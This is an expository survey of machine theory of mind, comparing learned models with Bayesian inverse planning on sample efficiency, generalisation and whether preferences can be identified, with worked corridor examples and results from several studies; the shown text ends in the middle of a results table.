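# Learned Models of Mental States: Data Requirements and Failure in New Situations

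## Two ways to infer a mental state from behaviour

Theory of mind is the ability to explain what others do by what they want and believe. Machine theory of mind is the attempt to build that ability into software. The software estimates the goal, preference or belief behind the movements of an agent, which may be a person, a robot or a dot in a simulated maze. Robots that share a kitchen or a building site with people could use these estimates, as could AI systems that must infer what people value from how they act.

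Nobody can see a mental state, and any short stretch of behaviour fits many of them. *Satisficing Mentalizing* (Pöppel and Kopp, 2019) describes somebody walking towards the office kitchen with a mug in her hand. An onlooker will conclude that she wants coffee and believes there is some, even if the onlooker knows it has just run out. But she might be going to wash the mug. Because the walk alone doesn't show which explanation is right, some researchers also use a large body of earlier behaviour, from which a model learns what usually occurs together. Others write down an assumption about how people choose, and have a program use it to infer the cause of a choice.

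### States, actions and what lies behind them

Both approaches use terms from the Markov decision process, the standard mathematical model of an agent making a series of choices. A *state* is everything about the situation that bears on the next choice. An *action* is something the agent can do in a given state, and it leads to a new state. In the golf example from *Action understanding as inverse planning* (Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2009), the state includes the hole, the score, the stroke number and the position of the ball, and an action is a choice of club and shot. A *trajectory* is the record of states and actions over time.

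A *policy* is the agent's rule for acting, which gives the probability of each action in every state. *Reward* is a number for how good or bad an outcome is for the agent. In golf, for example, the reward is minus one per shot. A preference here means a whole reward function. A goal is a simple case, in which every step has a small negative reward until the agent reaches a particular place. A *belief* is the agent's estimate of the state, which can be wrong. Beliefs matter whenever the agent sees only part of its surroundings.

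The observer sees the agent's trajectory and usually has a map of the environment. The agent's goal, reward function and belief are hidden, and *m* (for mental state) can stand for any of these three.

### Fitting a function

An end-to-end mental-state learner is a function, in practice a neural network, that takes in a trajectory and an environment and outputs a mental state or a prediction of the next action. Training adjusts the network's parameters to reduce its errors on many examples that come with the right answer. Nobody specifies how agents choose. In *Machine Theory of Mind*, Rabinowitz, Perbet and colleagues (2018) deliberately built ToMnet, the standard example, without a hand-written model of the agent, and they did not assume that the agents acted optimally.

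A recording of behaviour already contains the right answers for a network that predicts the next action. Recordings of real people don't label their goals or beliefs, so the right answers are much harder to get for a network that has to name these. Doering, Malladi and colleagues (2026), in *Structured Machine Theory of Mind from Agent Trajectories*, avoided this problem by using simulated pedestrians walking among 24 places. The true answers were known because the simulator assigned each pedestrian its preferences and its beliefs about which places were open.

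### Running a planner backwards

Structured inverse planning goes back to the work of Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum, who compare it to vision. Computer graphics turns a scene into an image, and vision has to recover the scene from the image. In the same way, planning turns goals and beliefs into actions, and an observer has to recover the goals and beliefs from the actions. Their tool for the reversal is Bayes' rule, which for mental states reads:

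P(m | actions, environment) ∝ P(actions | m, environment) × P(m)

The left-hand side is the posterior, the probability of a mental state given what the agent did and where. The sign ∝ means "in proportion to". The program computes the right-hand side for every candidate mental state, then scales the results so that they add up to one. P(m) is the prior, or how plausible the mental state was before the agent moved. The remaining term is the likelihood, the probability that an agent with that mental state would have done what the observed agent did. To find it, a planning algorithm computes how an agent with each candidate mental state would behave in this particular environment.

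Researchers still build systems this way. In *Structured LLM Reasoning for Zero-Shot Human–Robot Coordination Under Hidden Goals* (2026), a robot must infer which structure its human partner is trying to build. A language model replaces the planner and predicts what the human would do under each candidate target. A second step compares those predictions with what the human did.

To get from a plan to a probability, the planner needs a rationality model, meaning a rule that turns goals and beliefs into actions. Perfect rationality won't do, because a single misstep would then rule out the true goal for good. The usual choice is the Boltzmann rule, which Baker, Tenenbaum and Saxe, in *Bayesian models of human action understanding*, had already used in this form:

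P(a | s, g) ∝ exp(β Q_g(s, a))

Here Q_g(s, a) is the value of taking action *a* in state *s* for an agent with goal *g*. It combines the immediate penalty for the action with the value expected from the state it leads to. The exponential makes better actions more likely without making bad ones impossible. β sets how strongly the agent favours better actions. At β = 0 it picks at random, and at a very high β it almost always picks the best option. The rule therefore describes an agent that mostly heads for its goal but sometimes makes mistakes.

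### Two goals and a wall

Suppose an agent stands in a corridor with goal A three steps to its left and goal B three steps to its right, and each step has a reward of −1. If the agent wants A, a step left has a value of −3 (three steps directly to A) and a step right has a value of −5 (one step right, then four left). If it wants B, the values swap. Take β = 1 and a prior of 0.5 for each goal.

The agent steps left. The Boltzmann rule gives this step a probability of e⁻³ / (e⁻³ + e⁻⁵), or 0.88, if the agent wants A, and 0.12 if it wants B. The priors are equal, so the posterior for A is also 0.88. A second step left multiplies the odds of A by e² (about 7.4) again, which raises the posterior to 0.98. With a different prior, an observer who started out 90 per cent sure of B would still put the probability of A at only 0.45 after the first step.

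An end-to-end learner can reach the same figure without a planner. Suppose it trains on thousands of recordings from this corridor, in which agents follow the Boltzmann rule and want A and B equally often. Of the agents whose first step was left, 88 per cent were heading for A, so a well-fitted network will output 0.88.

If a wall is now placed just to the agent's right, the only route to either goal begins with a step to the left. The planner recomputes and predicts that the agent will go left whether it wants A or B, so the two likelihoods are equal and the posterior stays at 0.5. B may now be much farther away, but this doesn't affect the result because the Boltzmann rule compares the actions available to an agent with a given goal, not the goals themselves. A network that has memorised "left means A" still outputs 0.88, which was a good answer in the original corridor.

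A learner need not be this crude. It takes the environment as an input, so if it was trained on many layouts, it may have learned how walls affect movement. The inverse planner handles walls correctly even if it has no earlier examples of them, provided its map shows them. Baker, Tenenbaum and Saxe had this contrast in mind from the start. They objected to an earlier scheme in which the observer learns the agent's policy for each goal. They argued that such policies take many observations to learn and stop applying once the environment changes.

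People seem to reason about walls much as the planner does. In one of the 2009 experiments, 16 volunteers watched dots move through small mazes and rated how likely each dot was to be heading for A, B or C. When a solid wall made the shortest routes to A and B overlap, the volunteers rated those two goals similarly until the dot had cleared the wall. When the wall had a gap but the dot still went around the wall, the ratings for B dropped early, because a dot heading for B would have gone through the gap.

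The best inverse-planning model, which allowed for an occasional change of goal, had a correlation of 0.97 with the volunteers' ratings, but a rule that used only the dot's last move reached 0.96. On most trials the last move pointed at the right goal, and the rule did badly only on a small group of trials where the last move was ambiguous but the path as a whole was not. A shortcut can therefore look nearly as good as inverse planning until it is tested on cases where the two give different answers. The list of goals that the model includes also matters as much as the planner. A version of inverse planning that allowed only one fixed goal per dot reached only 0.82, below the shortcut, because it had to treat every detour as noise.

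These correlations measure agreement with people watching hand-designed dots, not accuracy about a real person's mental state. Pöppel and Kopp ran their models on the moves of people who had navigated mazes, sometimes without knowing which exit was theirs. They found that a model tracking every possible mental state at once quickly required too much computation and was not always accurate. Switching between simpler, specialised models predicted the moves better.

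### Why leave the rationality model out?

Ho and Griffiths (2021) explain in *Cognitive science as a source of forward and inverse models* that an engineer who knows what a rational agent values can derive its behaviour in any new environment. They add, however, that people aren't rational. Since the 1970s, psychologists have documented systematic departures from rationality in people's decisions. The Boltzmann rule doesn't capture these, because it allows only for errors that become rarer the worse they are for the agent. Adding the known biases one by one makes a model more accurate in the situations where psychologists found them, but it is hard to know which biases will appear in a new situation.

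A person in the corridor might set off to the left nine times out of ten from habit, whichever goal she wants. Her first steps would then carry no information about her goal, so the correct posterior is 0.5. The planner, with β = 1, gives 0.88 after one step and 0.98 after two, which is less accurate than keeping its prior. *Human irrationality* (2021) also concludes, from a wider analysis of biases, that wrongly assuming rationality can lead to worse inference than not updating at all. An end-to-end learner trained on recordings of this person, labelled with her goals, would learn that going left is uninformative and output 0.5.

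A planner could fit β to the same labelled recordings instead of fixing it at 1. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022) tests this approach on simulated biases. In the woman's case, the best-fitting β is zero. The posterior returns to 0.5, but only because the planner treats her steps as random, so it can't infer anything from her later, more deliberate steps either.

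How much a wrong rationality model matters is debatable. In the simulations of *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (2019), methods that learned how the demonstrator plans did better overall than methods that assumed an optimal or Boltzmann-rational demonstrator. But when the demonstrator was biased and made no random errors, assuming optimality sometimes worked better than learning a model. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (2022) shows that, under specified conditions, small errors in the human model lead to only small errors in the inferred reward. A wrong rationality model is therefore a reason to consider doing without one, but a weaker reason when the model is only slightly wrong.

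### Predicting an action without inferring a mental state

A structured inverse planner predicts behaviour from the mental states it infers. It weights the probability of an action under each candidate goal by the posterior for that goal, then adds the results. After one step left in the open corridor, the chance of a second step left is 0.88 × 0.88 + 0.12 × 0.12, or about 0.79. *AutoToM* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) treats "what does she believe?" and "what will she do next?" as separate queries to the same probabilistic model.

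A network trained only on next actions can learn to output 0.79 with nothing inside it that corresponds to a goal. In *Modeling Others' Minds as Code*, Jha, Huang and colleagues (2025) leave out mental states on purpose. They argue that much everyday behaviour follows a script. For example, a driver who sees somebody step onto a crosswalk doesn't need to know where the pedestrian is going. Their system, ROTE, has a language model write many short programs that could have produced the observed behaviour, weights the programs using Bayes' rule, and predicts the next action from the most probable ones. This is Bayesian inference without goals, beliefs or a planner run in reverse. ROTE beat rival methods by as much as 50 per cent in a gridworld and a household simulator, and in the gridworld it predicted people's moves about as well as other people did.

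That is enough for some purposes, but not for a robot that has to fetch what somebody is looking for, or for anyone asking what she would do if she learned that the shop was shut. Doering and colleagues designed their network for questions of this second kind. It predicts a destination from explicit estimates of preference and belief, so an experimenter can change the belief and see how the prediction changes. Marking a place as closed made it a less likely destination, though the effect was not simple. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, give another reason to care about mental states. If an agent acts as if it had a certain goal, an observer can form reasonable expectations about what it will do in situations where nobody has observed it, within limits that they derive mathematically.

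It is also hard to tell from a model's outputs which of the two it is doing. Doering and colleagues point out that, without true labels, nobody can distinguish a model that infers mental states from one that has learned something merely correlated with them. Pöppel and Kopp score their models on predicted moves and argue that this also tests the inferred mental states, because different mental states lead to very different moves in their mazes. The argument seems fair for their mazes, but it would fail at the wall, where an agent that wants A and an agent that wants B take the same first step. A model could predict that step every time without containing any information about which agent it was watching.

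## Sample efficiency: what counts as data and why assumptions save it

In the corridor, the end-to-end learner needed thousands of recordings of other agents to match an answer that the inverse planner gave without any. If those recordings are counted, the planner has far better sample efficiency, meaning that it needs less data for a given accuracy. Both methods needed only a single step from the agent being interpreted.

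### Four kinds of data

"Data" can mean at least four things here, and they have very different prices.

- Training agents are the individuals whose behaviour a model learns from. If they are people, researchers have to recruit them and usually pay them.
- Training environments are the layouts or situations in which those agents act. A simulator can produce millions of mazes, but nobody can record people in a million kitchens.
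- Test-time observations are the moves of a new agent that the model receives before it has to give an answer. A robot helping a stranger may get only a few.
- Labelled mental states are the true goals, preferences or beliefs behind recorded behaviour. They are cheap for simulated agents and scarce for people.

A method can need little of one of these kinds of data and a lot of another. Even with the same number of moves, recordings of a thousand people in one kitchen show how people differ but not how the layout affects them, while recordings of one person in a thousand kitchens show the reverse.

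Structured inverse planning can work without labels or a set of agents to train on because researchers specify the effects of actions, the candidate goals and the rationality model by hand. Fitting the rationality parameter β still requires some recorded behaviour.

### What an assumption is worth

A standard result in learning theory gives a rough price for doing without assumptions. Suppose a learner has a finite set H of candidate rules, each of which names one move for every context, and one of these rules is exactly right. The learner receives *n* randomly drawn contexts with the move that a person made in each, and it picks any rule that fits them all. With probability at least 1 − δ, that rule will be wrong in at most a fraction ε of future contexts, provided that

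n ≥ (ln|H| + ln(1/δ)) / ε

where |H| is the number of rules. The field is called "probably approximately correct" (PAC) learning, with δ standing for the "probably" and ε for the "approximately". The University of Illinois' *Lecture 24* (2025) sketches the proof for yes/no answers, and IISc's *Lecture-06*, from the Indian Institute of Science, gives the same bound for any set of answers.

In this proof, a rule is bad if it is wrong more than a fraction ε of the time. A bad rule fits one random example with probability at most 1 − ε, so it fits *n* of them with probability at most (1 − ε)ⁿ, which is less than e^(−εn). There are at most |H| bad rules, so the chance that any of them fits all the examples is at most |H| × e^(−εn). Requiring this to be at most δ and solving for *n* gives the bound.

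Now suppose a woman can move in four directions and can be in any of 10,000 contexts, each a combination of her position and the layout around her. She always makes the same move in the same context. A learner that assumes only this has to consider every table that assigns one of four moves to each context. There are 4^10,000 such tables, and the natural logarithm of that number is about 13,863. With ε and δ both at 0.05, the bound is (13,863 + 3) / 0.05, or about 277,000 examples.

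Suppose instead that the learner assumes she plans. Her planner has five adjustable quantities, say the reward she gets from each of four objects and the penalty for each step, and each can take ten values. That makes 100,000 settings, whose logarithm is 11.5, so the bound falls to about 290 examples. A bad setting has roughly one chance in three million of fitting all 290, so it is unlikely that any bad setting among the 100,000 will fit them all.

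Doubling the number of contexts doubles the number of examples needed for the table but doesn't change the number needed for the planner, which can work out her move in a context she has never been in. Giving the planner ten times as many settings would make it more flexible and add only 46 examples, because the bound grows with the logarithm of the number of rules.

Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025), in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, make the same point about a maze without counting examples. To learn what counts as success, a model only needs examples that rank routes reaching the goal without crossing a wall above all others, but to learn the best policy directly, it needs examples that determine the best direction in every cell.

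### How far to trust the comparison

The figure of 277,000 examples is an upper bound, so fewer may be enough. If all 10,000 contexts are equally common, a learner that memorises every move it has seen her make and guesses elsewhere will be right 95 per cent of the time after about 27,000 examples. If she spends four-fifths of her time in one context and divides the rest evenly among the others, the learner needs about 55,000. The bound is therefore five to ten times what this learner needs in these cases.

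This shrinks the planner's advantage but doesn't remove it. For yes/no predictions, Hanneke (2015) proved in *The Optimal Sample Complexity of PAC Learning* that the number of examples needed in the worst case grows in proportion to (d + ln(1/δ)) / ε, and *Revisiting Agnostic PAC Learning* (2024) treats the question as settled. Here *d* (the Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension) is the largest number of contexts for which the rules in H can produce every possible pattern of answers. For a free table, *d* is the number of contexts, 10,000. For 100,000 rules, it can't exceed 16, because producing every pattern for 17 contexts would take 131,072 rules. So in the worst case, a better algorithm can't make up for a lack of assumptions.

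A more serious limit is that the bound assumes that one of the planner's settings is exactly right. Real people aren't that consistent, and the University of Illinois notes also give a version for when no rule is perfect:

n ≥ (ln|H| + ln(2/δ)) / 2ε²

With this many examples, every rule's error on the sample is within ε of its true error. The planner now needs about 3,000 examples and the table about 2.8 million. But the guarantee covers only how accurately the learner can compare the rules it has, so an assumption that saves data early on can limit accuracy later. If the planner's best setting gets 20 per cent of her moves wrong, more data won't bring its error below 20 per cent. The table can keep improving until the only errors left come from her own inconsistency.

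The examples must also be independent and come from the same distribution as the cases the learner will be tested on. Successive steps along one path are not independent, so 290 examples means something closer to 290 separate situations than to a walk of 290 steps. The guarantee doesn't extend to a building unlike those in the sample.

Finally, the number of parameters in a neural network, unlike in a free table, is often a poor guide to how much data it needs. Networks have enough parameters to represent a vast number of functions, which suggests that they should need an enormous amount of data. But as Swamy and colleagues point out, such arguments often predict the behaviour of deep networks badly, and larger networks often need no more examples than smaller ones. Most proposed explanations hold that training tends to find simple functions first.

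That tendency may even explain why learning a reward first can help. Swamy and colleagues used two methods to train language models to write summaries that people prefer. One adjusts the model directly on human comparisons between summaries. The other first fits a reward model to the same comparisons, then trains the language model against it. The researchers prove that the two methods give the same result under ideal conditions, with equally flexible reward models and policies, because fitting a reward model adds no information. But in their experiments, fitting one first gave better summaries from the same starting model and human data.

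They favour the explanation that judging a good summary is easier than writing one, so the reward is a simpler function and takes fewer examples to learn. They support this with the finding that a reward model much smaller than the language model was about as good at picking the best of several summaries as a reward model of the same size as the language model. They present the explanation as the hypothesis with the least evidence against it, not as proven. It also concerns explicit comparisons between texts, which show what people want much more directly than a walk to the kitchen does.

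### ToMnet: getting the assumption from other agents

An assumption about a new agent can also come from data on earlier ones. Suppose we know from past recordings that agents of a certain kind all plan the same way and differ only in which of four objects they prefer. Only four rules are then possible for the next agent, and the bound on test-time observations drops from 290 to 88. ToMnet, the end-to-end learner that Rabinowitz and colleagues built in 2018, uses this approach, which they call meta-learning, or learning to learn. It trains on many agents so that it can model a new one quickly and accurately.

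ToMnet has three parts. The character net turns each of the agent's past episodes into a list of numbers and adds the lists together. The total is the character embedding, a summary of what the agent is like in general. The mental-state net uses this embedding and what the agent has done so far in the current episode to produce a second summary for the present situation. The prediction net uses both summaries and the current state of the maze to output the probability of each next move, the probability that the agent will eventually take each object, and a map of where the agent is likely to spend its time.

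All three parts train together on the errors in these predictions. The weights are the same for every agent and come to encode what the training agents have in common. For a new agent, the weights stay fixed and only the summaries change. Rabinowitz and colleagues compare the weights to a prior and the character embedding to a posterior.

The simplest experiment in "Machine Theory of Mind" shows what the training agents contribute. Every agent had fixed probabilities of moving up, down, left or right or staying put, whatever the maze looked like. In one "species", most agents had a single move they nearly always made, and in another they moved much more randomly. The researchers trained a separate ToMnet on 1,000 agents sampled from each species.

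After a new agent moves left once, Bayes' rule gives a probability of 0.96 that it will move left again if it comes from the most predictable species, and 0.25 if it comes from the most random one. ToMnet's estimates came close to the exact Bayesian answers after one observation and after five. It had learned from the 1,000 agents how much to infer from a single observation. A statistician who already knew how the species was made could have calculated this without seeing any agents.

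The next agents planned optimally in an 11-by-11 grid with randomly placed walls and four objects, and each agent strongly preferred one object. In one experiment, a fifth of the agents also had a very high penalty per move, so they usually took the nearest object. Given a single past episode in which an agent went out of its way for a distant object, ToMnet predicted that it would seek the same object from anywhere in a new maze. Given an episode in which the agent took the nearest object, ToMnet's prediction was more cautious and leaned towards whichever object would be nearest next time. This was sensible because a single path to a nearby object could reflect either a high movement penalty or a preference for that object.

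Rabinowitz and colleagues then turned to agents that were themselves neural networks, trained by trial and error. Some were blind, some saw only the squares around them, and some could also remember what they had seen. The researchers trained ToMnet on 120 of these agents and tested it on another 120. Each group contained only 30 distinct networks, because the researchers made four agents from each network by swapping which object it responded to.

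For each test agent, ToMnet received four past episodes and the current one so far. It gave the agent's actual next move a probability of 0.48 (a geometric mean, calculated from the published losses). Without the character net and the mental-state net, the probability was 0.33, and a random guess among five moves would get 0.2. The past episodes helped more than the current one. The probability was 0.42 with only the character net, which processes the past episodes, and 0.38 with only the mental-state net, which processes the current one. With both nets, it was 0.49 for the training agents, so ToMnet did almost as well on new agents of the same kinds as on those it had trained on.

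ToMnet saw those few episodes only after a great deal of training. For the random movers, it trained on 40,000 batches of 16 examples, or 640,000 examples in all. For the other experiments, it trained on 2 million batches, or 32 million examples. With 120 agents, that averages roughly 270,000 appearances per agent. Producing the agents took over 100 million steps of simulated practice. Rabinowitz and colleagues say that they picked sensible-looking settings and did not tune them systematically, so less training might have worked. Still, no study of real people could supply anything like 32 million examples. ToMnet used few observations at test time and fairly few agents, but a very large amount of simulated behaviour.

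Unlike these predictions, predicting beliefs required labelled mental states. The researchers first trained the agents to output, at every step, the probability that each object was in each of the 121 squares or missing altogether. They then trained ToMnet to predict these outputs from the agents' movements. The outputs came from the same internal memory as the agents' moves but did not influence them, so these labels are not quite the beliefs that the agents acted on.

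Rabinowitz and colleagues expect that this method won't scale in its current form, because it needs access to other people's beliefs, which nobody has. They suggest that a learner might start from reports of its own mental states, as people perhaps do, though these reports may be biased and noisy. The method also couldn't predict what somebody believes about every aspect of the world.

### One demonstration and a lot of practice

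*Consistent Zero-Shot Imitation with Contrastive Goal Inference* (Wantlin, Zheng and Eysenbach, 2026) describes CIRL, a system that trains without demonstrations, rewards or labels from anyone else. CIRL sets itself goals in an environment, favouring places it has rarely visited, and practises reaching them. When it later receives a single demonstration, it infers the demonstrator's goal and heads for it.

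What makes one demonstration enough is a strong assumption, namely that a single goal state can summarise the behaviour. CIRL doesn't have to search through all possible reward functions, only through places that the demonstrator might be trying to reach. The posterior it approximates is

P(g | τ) ∝ P(g) exp(Σ r_g − log Z_g)

where τ is the demonstration, Σ r_g is the reward that it would earn if *g* were the goal, and Z_g reflects how much reward other paths would earn for that goal. Dividing by Z_g corrects for how easy a goal is to reach. If most paths pass through the middle of a room, a demonstration that does so is weak evidence that the middle was the goal. Wantlin and colleagues prove that an earlier method without this correction systematically misidentifies what the demonstrator is doing.

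They report that CIRL imitates better than earlier methods of its kind, including on some standard control tasks that have no particular goal state. But CIRL needs an environment where it can practice by trial and error, which is easy to provide in a simulator and much harder in someone's home.

### Real people and a borrowed theory

Researchers can't use a simulator to produce more real people. Bourgin, Peterson and colleagues (2019), in *Cognitive Model Priors for Predicting Human Decisions*, found a way around this for choices between gambles, such as an even chance of winning or losing $100 against a guaranteed $0. Their models predict what proportion of people will choose each gamble. The study tests how well models predict actions, not how well they infer mental states, but unlike work on mazes, it uses human data to directly compare networks with and without a psychological theory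 behind them.

The theory was BEAST (Best Estimate and Sampling Tools), which adds four human tendencies to a gamble's expected value. Two of them are assuming the worst outcome and treating all outcomes as equally likely. In a 2015 competition with 90 gamble problems, BEAST's predictions were typically off by about 10 percentage points. A standard neural network that received only the payoffs and probabilities was off by 27. (These are square roots of the published mean squared errors.)

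Bourgin and colleagues combined the two. They generated about 100,000 new gamble problems, used BEAST to predict how people would choose in each, and trained a network to reproduce the predictions. They then trained it further, in very small steps, on the real choices from the competition. The typical error fell to about 7 points, lower than that of the theory or any earlier hybrid in their comparison. The synthetic choices required no human data. Unlike the planner in the bound, the network could depart from the theory wherever people did.

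To see how long the benefit lasts as the training data grows, they collected choices13k, a set of 242,879 human choices on 13,006 problems. They trained the same kind of network on growing shares of it, with and without the head start from BEAST, and tested both versions on held-out problems.

| Share of training set | Problems (approx.) | Reduction in mean squared error from the head start |
|---|---|---|
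| 1% | 100 | 0.023 |
| 25% | 2,600 | 0.0009 |
| 50% | 5,200 | 0.0003 |
| 75% | 7,800 | 0.0002 |
| 100% | 10,400 | 0.00002 |

With the smallest amount of data, starting from the theory cut the network's error by more than half, from 0.039 to 0.016. With all the data, the errors of the two networks were practically equal, at 0.00945 and 0.00947. For the network that started from the theory, 4 per cent of the data was enough to beat every other type of machine-learning model tested.

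The curve probably overstates the theory's benefit a little. Bourgin and colleagues drew the choices13k problems from the same synthetic set that BEAST had already been run on, so the pretrained network had trained on BEAST's predictions for the test problems, though not on people's choices.

Ho and Griffiths describe a similar pattern in later work on a dataset of this size. Researchers built networks whose structure followed a classic theory. One network could learn any utility function but had to combine utilities and probabilities as expected utility theory prescribes. With the whole dataset, an unconstrained network predicted choices better than any existing theory. A mixture of the classic theories did equally well and came close to that accuracy with far less data.

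It is hard to say how much data machine learning needs to outperform psychological theories. Ho and Griffiths report that psychological theories did best in a competition with 90 problems and that "relatively generic" machine learning overtook them in a 2018 competition with 210. But Bourgin and colleagues, who submitted the winning entry in 2018, list it among the models that used features designed with psychological theory in mind. Their networks that received only the raw gambles needed a much larger dataset to do well. The 2018 result therefore doesn't show that 210 problems are enough to do without theory.

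All of this depends on already having a good theory. Psychologists had studied choices between gambles for decades, and BEAST was designed to cover the known ways people depart from expected utility. No comparable theory exists for behaviour in general. Ho and Griffiths write that engineers often ask them for an up-to-date model of human behaviour to plug into a control system, and that they have to reply that none exists.

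## What no amount of behavioural data can settle

A mental state is identifiable from a given kind of data if an unlimited amount of that data would single out one answer. In the walled corridor, the goal isn't identifiable from the first step, because that step is the same for both goals. An observer could record it a million times and still have a posterior of 0.5. With the gambles, more choices kept improving the predictions.

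The observer can easily resolve this ambiguity by watching until the agent has passed the wall, or by watching it in another layout. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, note that this sort of ambiguity disappears if the observer sees optimal behaviour in a wide enough range of environments. Another sort never disappears but is harmless. For example, doubling every reward doesn't change the best route. They argue that when the observer doesn't know how rational the person is, a harmful ambiguity remains in every environment.

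### One policy, several explanations

Armstrong and Mindermann describe a person as a pair. The reward function R is what she wants. The planner *p* turns any reward function into a policy, and it contains all her skill, biases and mistakes. Her policy is what comes out when the planner works on her reward:

π = p(R)

They then assume that the observer already knows the environment and what she would do in every state, so it has nothing left to learn by watching her. It only has to split π back into *p* and R.

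Suppose the woman in the corridor always walks to A by the shortest route, wherever the walls are. At least three pairs produce exactly this policy.

| Planner | Reward | How to help her |
|---|---|---|
| Rational: takes the route with the highest total | +100 at A, 0 at B, −1 per step | Take her to A |
| Anti-rational: takes the route with the lowest total | −100 at A, 0 at B, +1 per step | Keep her away from A |
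| Fixed habit: walks to A whatever the reward is | 0 everywhere | Nothing helps or harms her |

The anti-rational pair fits the behaviour because reversing the reward and reversing the planner cancel out. The Boltzmann rule has the same ambiguity, since changing the sign of β and of all the values Q leaves their product, and therefore every probability, unchanged.

The habit planner ignores the reward, so it would fit any other reward function equally well. This is enough to prove their first theorem, which holds that for every policy and every reward function, some planner produces that policy from that reward function. Even perfect knowledge of what she does therefore rules out no reward function. In Bayesian terms, the likelihood of her policy given R is a sum over possible planners, each weighted by its prior, so it is undefined without a prior over planners.

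In another pair, she wants to do exactly what she does, so if she drops her mug, she wanted to drop it. The reward is 1 for whichever action she takes and 0 for the rest, and the planner picks the action with the highest immediate reward.

An AI helper that picks the wrong pair can do a lot of damage. Its regret under a given reward function is the gap between the best result available and the result it gets. Armstrong and Mindermann apply an earlier theorem to show that, whatever an AI does without knowing the reward function, its regret under some reward function is at least half the worst possible regret.

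### Why simplicity doesn't pick the right pair

Infinitely many curves pass through any set of points, and scientists usually choose among them by preferring simple ones. Armstrong and Mindermann ask whether the same preference would favour the pair that people consider reasonable. They measure complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that outputs the pair, a standard way of making Occam's razor precise. Their argument has four steps.

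1. Any pair yields the policy with one short extra instruction, "run the planner on the reward". So no pair can be much shorter than the shortest program for the policy.
2. A few extra instructions turn the policy into the habit pair, or into the pair in which she wants whatever she does. These pairs are therefore about as short as any pair can be.
3. Two minus signs turn any pair into its reverse, so a sensible reward function and its exact opposite are about equally simple.
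4. The reasonable pair is probably longer, because it must say how strong each bias is in each situation. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. People also disagree, between and within cultures, about which behaviour is rational.

They only conjecture that the reasonable pair is longer, but they prove the rest for programming languages in which the small operations involved take little code.

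The conjecture is open to doubt. If people do plan, the shortest program for everything a person would do may already contain something like a planner and a reward, and separating the two might take little extra code. But that would only make the reasonable pair about as simple as the degenerate ones, and its reverse would be just as simple.

Another objection is that the same argument would make simplicity useless in physics, a conclusion few people accept. Physicists split the history of the universe into laws and starting conditions, and a degenerate split exists there too, with laws that produce the actual history from any starting point. The comparison seems to fail, though, because two splits of physics that predict the same events are mostly interchangeable, while the pairs in the table call for opposite kinds of help.

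### What can break the tie

People routinely infer what others want, and their inferences often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions they didn't learn from observation. They call these assumptions normative because the assumptions concern what counts as a likely preference and as roughly rational behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann hope that a few such assumptions, combined with enough data, would settle the rest.

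Some very weak assumptions help. If people are at least somewhat better than chance at getting what they want, we can rule out the anti-rational pair. If rewards stay in the same places when the walls move, it becomes much harder to explain everything a person does as something she wanted to do.

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) uses a different type of assumption: a limit, set in advance, on how far each of several imperfect demonstrators may fall short of optimal. The method then looks for the set of reward functions consistent with those limits, without needing a probabilistic rule such as Boltzmann's. The limits must come from a source other than the demonstrations.

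An observer that assumes less about a person also learns less about her preferences. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) considers a person who is still practising, and whose average regret shrinks towards zero. If the observer assumes only this, it can infer her preferred action in each state but, in general, nothing about how she ranks the others. A stronger assumption, close to the Boltzmann rule, guarantees a limit on the error in the inferred reward, and that limit depends on how often she visited each state. But perfect Boltzmann behaviour is a demanding assumption for a learner, because she would have to know the exact value of every action.

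Evidence about how somebody reaches a decision can also help. In an example from Armstrong and Mindermann, Alice is playing poker against Bob and calls his bet. She may want his money and estimate from the cards that she is likely to win, or she may want to flatter him by letting him win and judge from his confident manner that she is likely to lose. These two rewards are exact opposites, yet both lead her to call. An observer who could read her algorithm could tell which one she had, but would still need to know that the part labelled "chance of winning" really represents that, which is easier to establish for a tidy program than for a brain.

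Most people would watch how Alice plays when she knows Bob's cards. This works only because they already assume that she is trying to get what she wants.

### Learning a demonstrator's biases

A student starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks and misses the deadline. With a Boltzmann model, we can't tell whether she underestimated the work and wanted to finish earlier, or overestimated it and wanted to finish even later. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases for Reward* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) tested whether a program could learn such biases from behaviour.

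They assumed throughout that a demonstrator plans in the same way in similar environments. An anti-rational planner could do that too, so they needed a further assumption and tried two. In one version, they gave the program the demonstrator's reward in some tasks. In the other, they gave it none of the rewards but assumed that the demonstrator was close to optimal.

The learned planner was a value iteration network. Value iteration works out how good each square of a map is from the squares around it, and repeats this until the influence of distant rewards has spread. The network imitates ten rounds of this process and learns the details from data. It is differentiable, meaning a computer can calculate how a small change in any of its numbers would alter the predicted moves. A program can therefore adjust either the planner or the rewards, holding the other fixed, until the predictions match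 the behaviour.

When the rewards behind 7,000 demonstrations were known, the program trained the planner on those demonstrations, froze it, and inferred the rewards behind another 1,000. When no rewards were known, it first trained the planner to imitate a simulated optimal agent, then adjusted the planner and the rewards together to fit 8,000 demonstrations.

All the demonstrators were simulated agents on 14-by-14 grids with seven rewarded or penalised squares. Two overvalued immediate rewards. The naive one gave in to small rewards on its way to a large one, while the sophisticated one foresaw the temptation and took a detour. A myopic agent saw only nearby rewards. An overconfident agent underestimated the risk of slipping sideways into a penalty, and an underconfident agent overestimated it. The sixth agent was unbiased. Each of the six had one version with random Boltzmann errors and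 one without, making 12 demonstrators.

The score is the reward an optimal planner collects when it uses the inferred reward function, as a percentage of the maximum. The table gives the average score and the scores for four of the demonstrators.

| Demonstrator | Network, assumes optimal | Network, assumes Boltzmann | Network, learns from known rewards | Network, learns from near-optimal start | Exact planner, assumes optimal |
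|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all 12 | 67.0 | 79.7 | 89.5 | 86.4 | 71.9 |
| Naive, no random errors | 86.4 | 74.4 | 91.1 | 87.5 | 96.1 |
| Overconfident, no random errors | 87.5 | 70.7 | 82.1 | 86.7 | 97.5 |
| Naive, random errors | 52.8 | 77.3 | 98.5 | 75.8 | 47.7 |
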